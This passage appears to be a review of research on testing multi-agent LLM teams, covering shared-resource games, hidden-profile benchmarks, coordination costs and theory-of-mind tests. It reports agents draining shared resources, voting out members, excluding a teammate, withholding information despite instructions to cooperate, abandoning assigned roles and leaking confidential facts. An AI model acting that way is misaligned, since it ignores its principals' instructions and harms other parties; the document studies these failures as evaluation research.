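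Two setups can also have the same success rate but very different outcomes. In Rehm's scarcest condition, extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did a reserve of 100 units. All 11 successful communities with extended reasoning had voted out at least one member, while ten of the 11 with the reserve kept all five. The success measure counted only members who starved, not those whom the others voted out.

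Which agent bears the loss can depend on what the tester measures. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on a shared processor, split into a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six runs. When the move was free, A and C tended to form an alliance that excluded B.

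The study treats the alliance as a failure, and it did leave B with nothing, but it completed two jobs. If the agents had taken turns, all three would have earned the bonus for the first stage, but those stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours and none of the agents could have afforded to finish. A test that reports only completed jobs would therefore favour the alliance.

Price results need the same careful interpretation. In a bargaining experiment from the same study, a supplier had a cost of 40 and a buyer could pay up to 120, leaving a surplus of 80 to divide. When the supplier knew the buyer's limit, it captured 56% of the surplus, equivalent to a price of about 85. With a cost of 70 and a limit of 150, it captured 68%. In one condition of this second version, the supplier knew only that the buyer was in a hurry and had no alternative, and almost no negotiations ended in a deal.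 An average price over completed deals would leave out these failures.

Time to agreement is easy to measure, but it depends on who decides that the agents agree. Huang and colleagues had three agents with different cultural norms plan a festival over ten rounds. A fourth agent, the mediator, summarised the discussion and scored how close they were to agreeing. When the mediator also proposed compromises, all three runs quickly passed the threshold for agreement. Without proposals, only one run did, and only at times. But the mediator was scoring the results of its own proposals, so a separate judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

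### What a stylised game can predict

These games may predict little about deployed teams. A company's purchasing agent has a budget and a contract rather than a table of payoffs. A manager may read its messages, and the agent can often walk away from a deal. Language models were also probably trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may give a textbook answer in the game but act differently when handling an invoice.

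Some evidence supports this objection. Rehm had agents vote on different versions of a law that would remove a member of the fishing community. Only 8% of votes were in favour when a preview named a member who would be removed immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview therefore showed no victim. A gap remained even when voters were shown the full program. If the presentation of a choice matters this much, the cooperation rate measured in one game poorly predicts cooperation in any other setting.

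Games can isolate the effect of an incentive. When a real team misses a deadline, the cause may be a conflict of interest, a lost message or a fact that one agent never received. A game can hold everything but the incentive fixed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used one to make a comparison that nobody could have made with a real power grid. They changed only how fast the reserve refilled, and the same agents went from preserving it to draining it.

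This is a good defence of comparisons within a game, but not of the absolute numbers. A finding that contracts work better than repeated play is more likely to carry over than a finding that a model cooperates 91% of the time, though neither is certain to. Testers can bring the game closer to real work by building it from a team's real incentives. For the book-finding team, they would score the worker on speed and the verifier on rejected titles, as the two departments do, and compare the results with a run in which both are scored on whether the user likes the books.

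### Bad values, weak planning or obedience?

Agents can catch all the fish in a lake because they are greedy, because they miscalculate or because they follow their instructions. Each cause needs a different remedy, but you can't identify the cause from the final stock of fish alone.

Weak planning explains much of the early GovSim record. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model alone how much to catch, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this question also kept the resource alive longer. Survival increased by an average of four months when each agent's memory included a sentence that gave the sustainable limit and warned what would happen if everyone exceeded it. The sentence was meant to prompt moral reasoning about the effects of everyone acting the same way. But it also meant the agents didn't have to calculate the limit themselves,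 so the gain may have had little to do with morality.

Short-sightedness may also explain the drained energy reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its value now. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why the agents drained it. They looked more like users who cared too little about later rounds, although this describes their choices and not necessarily how the models arrived at them.

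Agents that calculate correctly can still do poorly when they share a resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in a shared-resource game where some agents had power over others. Models such as o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B answered several types of question about the game almost perfectly, but their groups collapsed earlier than those of GPT-4o and o3.

A tester can automate one side of the cooperation to find out whether an agent is unwilling or unable to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where ten agents needed pieces of information from each other to complete tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all of them had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%,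 so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 understood the task but failed to cooperate.

The results for o3-mini need some caution because it answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, but the group's result fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. A model unwilling to share should have refused in both conditions. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, or it may have treated them differently from those from other agents. The same could be true of o3, although it also did badly in ordinary runs. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information, which suggests that incentives mattered even though they already had instructions to cooperate.

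When agents are given selfish instructions, obedience is the simplest explanation for selfish behaviour. The greedy newcomer in GovSim had orders to ignore the others' welfare, so its behaviour is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies. The agents in the energy test also had orders to protect their own supply. Wording can have a very large effect. In Rehm's votes, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents that accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A tester who wants to learn about a model's values should therefore run the same game with selfish, neutral and cooperative instructions. If the model overuses the resource only under selfish instructions, the fault probably lies with the person who wrote them.

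Sometimes it is unclear from the instructions which behaviour counts as obedient. In the warehouse test by Huang and colleagues, a packer lost points while it waited for a picker to bring items. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its role and started picking in nine of ten runs. GPT-4o mini never did, and in one example it waited until its score had fallen to −18.8. Huang and colleagues count leaving the role as the failure. But the agents had been told to maximise their scores, and apart from their job titles, their instructions included nothing about staying in their roles.

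## Facts withheld from some of the agents

Agents that share a goal can still make a bad decision if each holds only some of the relevant facts. To test for this, a tester divides the facts among the agents and leaves the team to pool them. The team as a whole still has every fact, unlike when a message fails to arrive, so a good enough discussion would recover them all.

The facts must be divided so that no single agent can complete the task alone. In the book-finding team, for example, only the planner might know that the user has read the forum's favourite book, and only the worker might know which book that is. If the team recommends that book anyway, the agents could have shared the facts poorly or reasoned poorly from them.

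To separate these explanations, the tester needs a control in which one agent holds all the facts. If that agent also fails, the task is too hard. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, generated travel-planning tasks that agents with all the facts solved 36.6% of the time, while agents that started with partial facts and talked solved them 49.8% of the time. On tasks like these, nobody can tell how many failures come from poor sharing. The tester should also have the agents vote before they talk, to check that none can answer from its own facts alone.

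### The hidden profile

In 1985, the social psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced a particularly hard version of this test, called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and only pooling the private facts reveals the right one. A 2012 review of such experiments, summarised by Babu and colleagues, found that human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew. They also reached the right answer less often than groups whose members had all the facts.

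Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for AI agents. In one of their tasks, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate before heavy rain resumes. All four know seven facts:

- A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
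- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. A mudslide has blocked the trails, and the school there is usable but lacks privacy.

On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also knows one more fact.

| Leader | Private fact | What it means with the next or previous fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With leader 2's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
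| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | With leader 1's fact: West City is out of reach |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | With leader 4's fact: the fire is on the tunnel route |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | With leader 3's fact: East Town is out of reach |

The group needs all four facts to rule out every option except the driveway to North Hill. If leader 4 never mentions the fire, the group rules out West City and drives to the tunnel. Leader 4 has no obvious reason to mention it, because a fire near a truck matters only to someone who knows where the truck was going. Li and colleagues did not tell the agents that the others held different facts.

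They gave three such tasks to 96 people in groups of four and to agents running GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of individual votes for the right option.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from all the facts, but worse at assembling them. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The people had an extra incentive because they earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group agreed on it.

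### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from published experiments with people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. To select them, they ran GPT-4.1 agents on each task ten times with all the facts and ten times with the facts divided among the agents, always without discussion. They kept a task if the agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts.

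The filter ensures that the tasks are solvable and that the shared facts mislead, at least for GPT-4.1. It doesn't check that every private fact is necessary, although the instructions for generating the tasks specified that each should be.

Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, agents with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Random guessing would score about 33%, since most of the tasks have three options and a few have four. Before discussion, the misleading shared facts had held the agents' scores to 8–22%, so the discussions did help most models.

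Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67.1%, but this was 31 percentage points below its own score with all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points. Models that reasoned better with all the facts were not reliably better at pooling facts through discussion. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The gap persists in at least some models from 2026. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran 195 HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which *RealCLI* (2026) dates to September. The group's vote was right in 24.6% of the discussions, while the model answered 89.7% of the tasks correctly when it had every fact. Babu and colleagues tested two other DeepSeek models from 2026. V4-Flash groups solved 38.4% of the tasks after an ordinary discussion, compared with 90.7% with all the facts. For V4-Pro, the figures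 were 43.1% and 95.4%.

In the discussions that Imel and colleagues recorded, a search for matching text found that agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full. The true share is higher, because the search would have missed paraphrases. But the discussions were not very informative. The model answered correctly 25.6% of the time after reading a full transcript, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes.

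The instructions may be one reason agents leave facts unmentioned. HiddenBench limits each message to one or two sentences, and in the runs by Imel and colleagues each agent spoke only twice. An agent with about five facts could not list them all within these limits.

### What helps the facts come out

Li and colleagues changed one part of the discussion at a time to find out what was going wrong. They ran most of these tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, so differences of about ten points may be noise.

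| Change | Correct votes |
|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds of discussion | 10.8%, 20.0%, 23.3%, 13.3% |
| Instruction to cooperate | 20.0–24.2% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Telling the agents that they hold different facts | 36.7% |
| Instruction to share all information | 46.7% |
| One dissenter in a group of four | 49.2% |

More rounds of discussion made little difference by themselves. The best result came from 15 rounds, and the drop at 20 could easily be due to chance. Discussion generally helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. However, each group size had its own tasks, and there were only five tasks for each size above four. A bigger group also usually has more private facts to collect, which makes the task harder.

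Dissenters are agents instructed to take an adversarial stance. One dissenter roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score, probably by keeping the group from settling too early on the option that the shared facts favoured. The score fell back to 34.2% with two dissenters and 24.2% with three. GPT-5-mini scored zero without dissenters and 36.1% when half or three quarters of the group dissented. Gemini-2.5-Flash's score fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with one dissenter. A team that already pools its facts well may have little to gain from an agent that argues with everyone, so designers should test whether a dissenter helps their own model before adding one.

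The clearest evidence comes from a separate set of 18 tasks. In one condition, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, a "secretary" agent summarised after each round what the others had disclosed. Li and colleagues also tested a two-stage protocol. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. In the second, each agent sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

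| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure removed nearly all the failures without changing the model, the task or the reasoning needed to solve it. Agents unable to combine facts from different speakers would have kept failing, so Li and colleagues attribute the failures to facts going unshared. The transcripts fit this explanation, since weaker models tended to agree at once on East Town, while Gemini-2.5-Pro remarked when a point was new to it and asked for missing facts. A related question, whether agents hold accurate beliefs about what others know, needs more direct tests.

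The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. In ordinary discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on the 18 tasks but 32.1% on the 58 HiddenBench tasks for four agents, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on the 18 tasks but 55.0% on the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues picked 15 of the 18 at random, so either the sample was unusually hard or the baseline runs differed in some other way. The two-stage protocol would probably show a smaller gain on the full benchmark. The protocol also comes close to forcing disclosure, because an agent that shares two facts per round could reveal four of its roughly five facts before the vote.

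### Silo-Bench and the cost of coordination

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, reached a different diagnosis with tasks that resemble programming exercises. They divided the data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. The 30 tasks fall into three levels:

- In the easiest, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number anywhere.
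- In the middle level, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours, for example to compute a running total.
- In the hardest, any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort all the numbers.

The amount of data grows with the team, so a drop in success could come from the larger task and not from poor coordination. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the same data to a single agent and calculated a relative coordination cost:

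coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ success rate of one agent with all the data)

If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team of two succeeds 41% of the time, the loss is 1 − 41 ÷ 80 = 49% of the single agent's success rate. The table gives both success rates and the resulting loss for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025.

| Team size | Collecting results | Working with neighbours | Exchanging all data |
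|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7%, 82.0%: cost 15% | 90.0%, 62.0%: cost 31% | 80.0%, 41.0%: cost 49% |
| 5 | 93.3%, 65.0%: cost 30% | 70.0%, 47.0%: cost 33% | 73.3%, 22.0%: cost 70% |
| 10 | 76.7%, 51.3%: cost 33% | 73.3%, 22.0%: cost 70% | 60.0%, 9.0%: cost 85% |
| 20 | 63.3%, 48.0%: cost 24% | 36.7%, 14.0%: cost 62% | 43.3%, 7.0%: cost 84% |
| 50 | 33.3%, 18.0%: cost 46% | 30.0%, 6.0%: cost 80% | 26.7%, 0%: cost 100% |
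| 100 | 20.0%, 10.0%: cost 50% | 13.3%, 5.0%: cost 62% | 10.0%, 0%: cost 100% |

A relative loss can look large when the baseline is low. The 100% loss at 100 agents is a drop of ten percentage points, while the 49% loss at two agents is a drop of 39.

The team figures in this comparison also don't match the study's overall results. They average about 62% for teams of two, but GPT-OSS-120B's success rate at that size is only 34.4% in the overall results, perhaps because the two analyses count success differently. With the lower figure, the average loss in success from coordination for two agents would be about 61% instead of 31%. The comparison is therefore evidence that coordination substantially reduces success, but its estimates of the loss are imprecise.

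DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the three models tested, but its success rate also fell steadily as teams grew, from 61.2% with two agents to 39.9% with ten and 18.1% with 100. All three models are now old, and Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The paper's main conclusion, based on the gap between partial and full credit, is that agents often gather the information but fail to combine it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88.0% partial credit but succeeded only 62.0% of the time, so many of its answers were close but wrong. In one run, an agent had all the data but submitted 619 instead of the correct 620.

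However, partial credit is weak evidence that agents gathered the data. In the sorting task, an agent could earn some just by sorting the numbers it started with. The logs of 301 runs are more informative. Of the 148 runs that failed, 86 included a wrong answer from an agent that had received everything it needed, so failing to combine the data is a real weakness. Submitting too early was more common. It happened in 112 of the failed runs, including one where an agent had heard from only 28 of 100 agents. In 90, the agents submitted different answers. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

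### Why the two benchmarks point to different failures

HiddenBench and Silo-Bench both divide information among agents, but they demand different things once the agents have shared it.

| | HiddenBench | Silo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What agents know about the split | Nothing | No agent has enough data to answer alone |
| Choosing what to share | Agents must judge which facts matter | The task description usually makes this clear |
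| Amount to combine | About eight statements | Data from up to 100 agents |
| Work that remains after sharing | Rule out the wrong options | Compute an exact answer |

Forced disclosure nearly solves the four leaders' problem, because once they share their facts, they need only two short inferences to choose North Hill. It could not solve the 50-agent sorting problem, because each agent would still have to produce the complete sorted list without an error, and even a single agent with all the data usually fails at that size.

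Silo-Bench's agents also know from the start that they have to ask for information, which removes much of the difficulty that HiddenBench measures. This knowledge explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed, accuracy reached only 36.7%, so agents can know that they lack information and still fail to find it.

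*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives three requirements that help sort these failures. A message must be able to carry enough information, the sender must select the relevant facts, and the recipient must use them correctly. HiddenBench mostly tests selection, while Silo-Bench puts much more weight on the recipient's use of the facts.

A team of agents can fail even when each agent's estimate is sensible, if the agents share their estimates but not the facts behind them. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both will say 50% and neither will learn anything. If each reports which connector it knows about, they can tell whether the order was filled correctly. In an experiment with a harder version involving several specifications,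 combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with 60 of 60 when the agents passed on the facts.

In another test, one agent held an error code and a second held a manual with 1,024 entries. The second agent sent the whole manual in compressed form, but Qwen3.5-27B still looked up the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases. It made no mistakes when it could reason for up to eight times as long. It also made none when the first agent sent the code and the second replied with only the relevant entry, an exchange that used a quarter of the message allowance. Three errors are too few to measure a failure rate, but the example shows why sharing everything works better for eight short facts than for a large body of data.

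A team can also give the correct final answer after pooling its facts poorly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, built a benchmark of medical and disaster-response questions that also checks the team's summary of the situation. In two comparisons, dividing entirely reliable facts among agents lowered the quality of the summary by about 34%, but lowered accuracy on the question by only 6.9% and 12.4%. The missing facts often didn't matter for the question asked but could matter for the next one, so a tester who scores only one answer may underestimate the damage.

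### Steering the discussion

Consilience, which Babu and colleagues published in August 2026, adds a controller that decides what should happen next in a discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The controller uses these estimates and the transcript to track uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature agreement. It then chooses one of four steps:

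- Challenge the leading answer.
- Clarify a disagreement.
- Seek a relevant fact that nobody has shared.
- Invite evidence from an agent that has said little.

For the first two steps, the agent that disagrees most speaks, and for the others, the agent that has spoken least. Before carrying out the chosen step, the system tries every alternative on a copy of the discussion and replaces the choice if it does much worse than the best alternative.

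On HiddenBench, a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% for agents that took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash groups reached 95.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups 100%. The trial step seems to add little accuracy, because the same rules averaged about 82% for the same models without it. Its statistical guarantee covers only how well the controller's proposal scores in a single round, not whether the final answer is right.

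Much of the gain may come from telling agents what to look for. Agents who are asked for a fact that nobody has shared learn that such facts exist, which HiddenBench normally conceals. In Babu and colleagues' tests, performance fell most without the step inviting quiet agents to speak, and it also fell without the request for new evidence. These results support the view that ordinary discussions fail because agents don't share the facts that only they hold.

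Consilience even beat agents that had all the facts, by an average of 13 points. Babu and colleagues suggest that hearing the evidence in stages makes it easier to combine. Imel and colleagues' results suggest that the design of HiddenBench may also have helped. Its shared facts mislead and its private ones point to the right answer, so any method that draws attention to private facts has an advantage. When Qwen2.5-7B received only the private facts, it answered 91.3% of the tasks correctly, 21.5 points more than when it received all the facts.

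To remove this advantage, Imel and colleagues created tasks in which the private facts are sometimes the misleading ones. Summaries that prioritized keeping the rarest facts led to the right answer in 90–97% of cases when the private facts were helpful and the shared ones misleading, but in only 18–40% when this was reversed. A method that works on HiddenBench may therefore do harm in a real team, where a fact known to only one agent could just as easily be misleading.

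The same experiments found a weakness in how models weigh facts after agents have shared them. The summary listed each fact with the names of the agents who had stated it. In the classic hidden-profile arrangement, removing these names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. The model seems to have treated a fact with four names as stronger evidence than a fact with one, although the only reason for the difference was that the testers had given the first fact to all four agents. So a team may still reach the wrong answer after sharing every fact if the record shows how many agents stated each one.

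Simpler changes to messages have had smaller effects. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided the evidence for a question between two agents and gave them separate message types for requests, evidence and final answers. Compared with free conversation, this format raised GPT-5-nano's score from 43.4 to 49.7 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 54.4 to 55.2. It also shortened their messages by about 70%, so it may be worth using even where it barely improves the answers.

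Another option is to train models to share information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the best option from a table of ratings that each could see only in part. They rewarded a message according to how much it raised the probability of the right option for the other agents. A rating that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits, one for each listener. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows is worth nothing. A question earns credit for what a truthful answer would be worth, and agents also earn credit for using what they hear.

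After this training, three small models improved on all seven collaboration tests that were not used in the training, including HiddenBench and Silo-Bench. The largest model had eight billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same training would help the much larger models that companies use as agents.

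## Whether agents track what the others know

An agent may keep a fact to itself because it has no room in its message, sees no use for the fact, or doesn't realise that the other agents don't know it. HiddenBench and Silo-Bench can't separate these causes. Theory-of-mind tests directly measure whether an agent represents what the others know and uses this to decide what to say, ask or do.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

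The false-belief test is one of the most widely used tests of theory of mind in people, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the best-known version, the tester tells a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The tester then asks where Sally will look for it when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Children typically develop theory of mind between the ages of three and seven.

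Language models often do well on such stories, but that doesn't guarantee they will make good decisions. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. The researchers had open models that are now old play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player would average 1 point per round and a random player 0.

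Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time but fell 0.97 points per round short of a perfect score, which is about as bad as playing at random. Playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have cut the shortfall to 0.05. A reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 fell only 0.07 points short, yet it predicted just 63.7% of its partner's moves correctly when asked. A tester therefore can't use prediction accuracy as a substitute for the game score, or the reverse.

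Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, measured both abilities on the same tasks. Agents move objects around a simulated house, where each can enter only some of the rooms, knows some private facts and can send only a few messages. At the end, each agent answers questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. These are the averages for the seven models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and o3:

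| | Tasks completed | Belief questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 19% | 19% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 45% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where no model succeeded at any task on all three attempts. They generated these tasks from a larger share of examples that models had failed, so the low completion rate is partly by design. On the standard tasks, there was no average gap between performance on the belief questions and on the tasks themselves, and only two of the seven models did better on the questions. The results show that models can know what a partner believes and still fail to act on it, but not that they usually fail in this way.

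Juneja and colleagues read the transcripts of 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of the failures to poor handling of who knew what. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never told the teammate who needed to know. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one run, the only agent that knew which table to use messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could.

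### Forecasting a colleague's next action

Reid and colleagues propose testing whether agents can predict each other's actions. They imagine a retailer whose sales agent forecasts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders a huge stock, but the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, so the consoles don't sell. In the test, each agent would write a one-sentence forecast of every other agent's next action before acting, and a separate monitor would compare the forecasts with what happens. If the inventory agent expected a price cut, the mismatch would reveal its mistaken assumption before the company deployed the team. Reid and colleagues don't report any results for this test.

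A forecasting test needs a simple baseline, because a colleague with fixed habits is easy to predict without tracking what it knows. In the rock, paper, scissors game, a program that only counted past moves made correct predictions 97.4% of the time. Testers should therefore include cases in which a colleague changes its behavior because it has learned something new. They should also check that the agent's own action fits its forecast, since Llama-2 predicted well but played badly.

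The scoring idea resembles an agent design by Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*. Their agent, running on GPT-4, writes down several guesses about another player's strategy and predicts that player's next move from each guess. A correct prediction earns a result of 1 and a wrong one −1. The agent then updates the value of the guess:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (result − old value)

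A guess's value starts at 0 and rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row. Once the value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that guess. A single wrong prediction would then cut the value from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent would stop relying on the guess.

In a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors, the agent earned little or lost points until a guess passed the threshold, and did consistently well afterwards. Versions that didn't score their guesses did worse. But in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an older type of program trained by trial and error earned more overall. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed rules, such as always defecting, can earn high rewards in that game without inferring anything about the other player. A high score is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind unless players who ignore their partners do badly in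 that game.

### Hints and silent coordination

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team must build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, with a limited supply of hints that reveal only the colour or number of a teammate's cards. If a hint tells a player that one of its cards is a 1, the player has to work out whether the teammate who gave the hint meant "play this now".

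*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had teams of five agents play Hanabi. For each hint, the giver wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint, and the recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. A judge model scored how well these statements matched. All 14 models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how a teammate would interpret theirs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for interpretation and 68 for prediction. These scores may be too high if agents running on the same model tend to explain a hint in the same way.

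Another test allows no communication. A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) made the obvious choice depend on what each player knows, so they call it an "epistemic" Schelling point.

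In a game released in July 2026, two copies of a model each choose one of four words and win if they choose the same one. In one example, one player is a tailor and the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't allow for tailoring, so the tailor has to adapt |
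| Neither player | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either job |

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only about 20–30% of games when just one player knew, usually because the player who knew didn't allow for the other's ignorance. When neither knew, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and in almost none otherwise. Even Gemini struggled without that instruction.

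The ranking calls for some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the players' reasoning, which may have given it an advantage. The test also used only ten scenarios, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people. When neither player knows the other's job, a sensible person might choose "stitches" because it connects two of the other words.

### Saying too little and saying too much

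An agent that misjudges what others know can withhold a fact they need, repeat one they already know or reveal one they shouldn't know. Testers need to score these errors separately, because an agent can avoid one by committing another. For example, an agent that says nothing avoids repeating or revealing facts but withholds the ones others need, while sharing everything has the opposite effect.

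Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, tested two agents that sort objects into four bins on a table. Each agent can reach only two of the bins and holds only some of the rules, such as that two objects belong in the same bin. The researchers trained small open models under four sets of communication rules. They also tested a checker, a program that rejects moves that are impossible, repeat shared facts or conflict with what the agent can deduce. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

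| What the agents may do | Success without checker | Success with checker | Redundant sharing without checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% | 59.9% |
| Share only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 79.4% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 94.3% | None |

Without the checker, the agents that could both share and ask left 13.0% of requests unanswered, and 59.9% of the facts they shared were redundant. A single measure, such as the number of messages sent, would not have revealed either problem.

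The silent agents did best because they could try placements until one worked. Unlike the others, they also did not write out their reasoning. Silent agents that did write it out succeeded only 38.3% of the time without the checker.

In games with 30 human participants, the talking and silent agents had similar success rates (92.2% and 91.1%) and took about the same number of steps. But the silent agent's games had nearly twice as many rejected placements, and participants found that agent more confusing. Mistakes do little harm in a tabletop game, but trial and error would be a poor strategy for an agent that orders books or makes payments.

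*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in May, adds secrets that agents must keep. It has 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents can send public or private messages. In one, a manager, a human-resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The human-resources agent must share the facts the others need without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

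A judge model scores whether agents share what they should, ask the right colleague for what they lack, protect secrets and do all this quickly. The table shows results for three of the six models when given ordinary instructions. Scores for sharing and asking range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Sharing | Asking | Serious privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.61 | 0.21 | 24.3% |
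| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 does better on leaks and GPT-5 does better on sharing, so which model a tester would prefer depends on which of the two is measured. Agents can sometimes improve on both. When GPT-4o received an analysis of what each colleague knew and wanted before every turn, its sharing score rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and its violation rate fell from 9.2% to 1.9%.

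Asking was the weakest skill for every model. In 79.8% of failed inquiries, the agent never asked, and in most of the rest it chose the wrong colleague or channel. The instructions listed the facts each agent could share, so the sharing score partly measures whether an agent follows a list. An agent had to work out for itself what to ask, so the asking score is a better test of whether it notices that others know something it doesn't.

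### A model of other minds or a learned pattern?

When a language model answers that Sally will look in the basket, it may be representing what she saw, or it may be drawing on the many versions of the story in its training text. *FANToM* (2023), an earlier test based on conversations, cites evidence that models at the time could not reason about beliefs reliably. Rocca and colleagues suspect that familiar stories still inflate scores, because most models did badly in their word game, which has no story to recognise. But a model could also fail the game because it misjudges which word is the obvious one.

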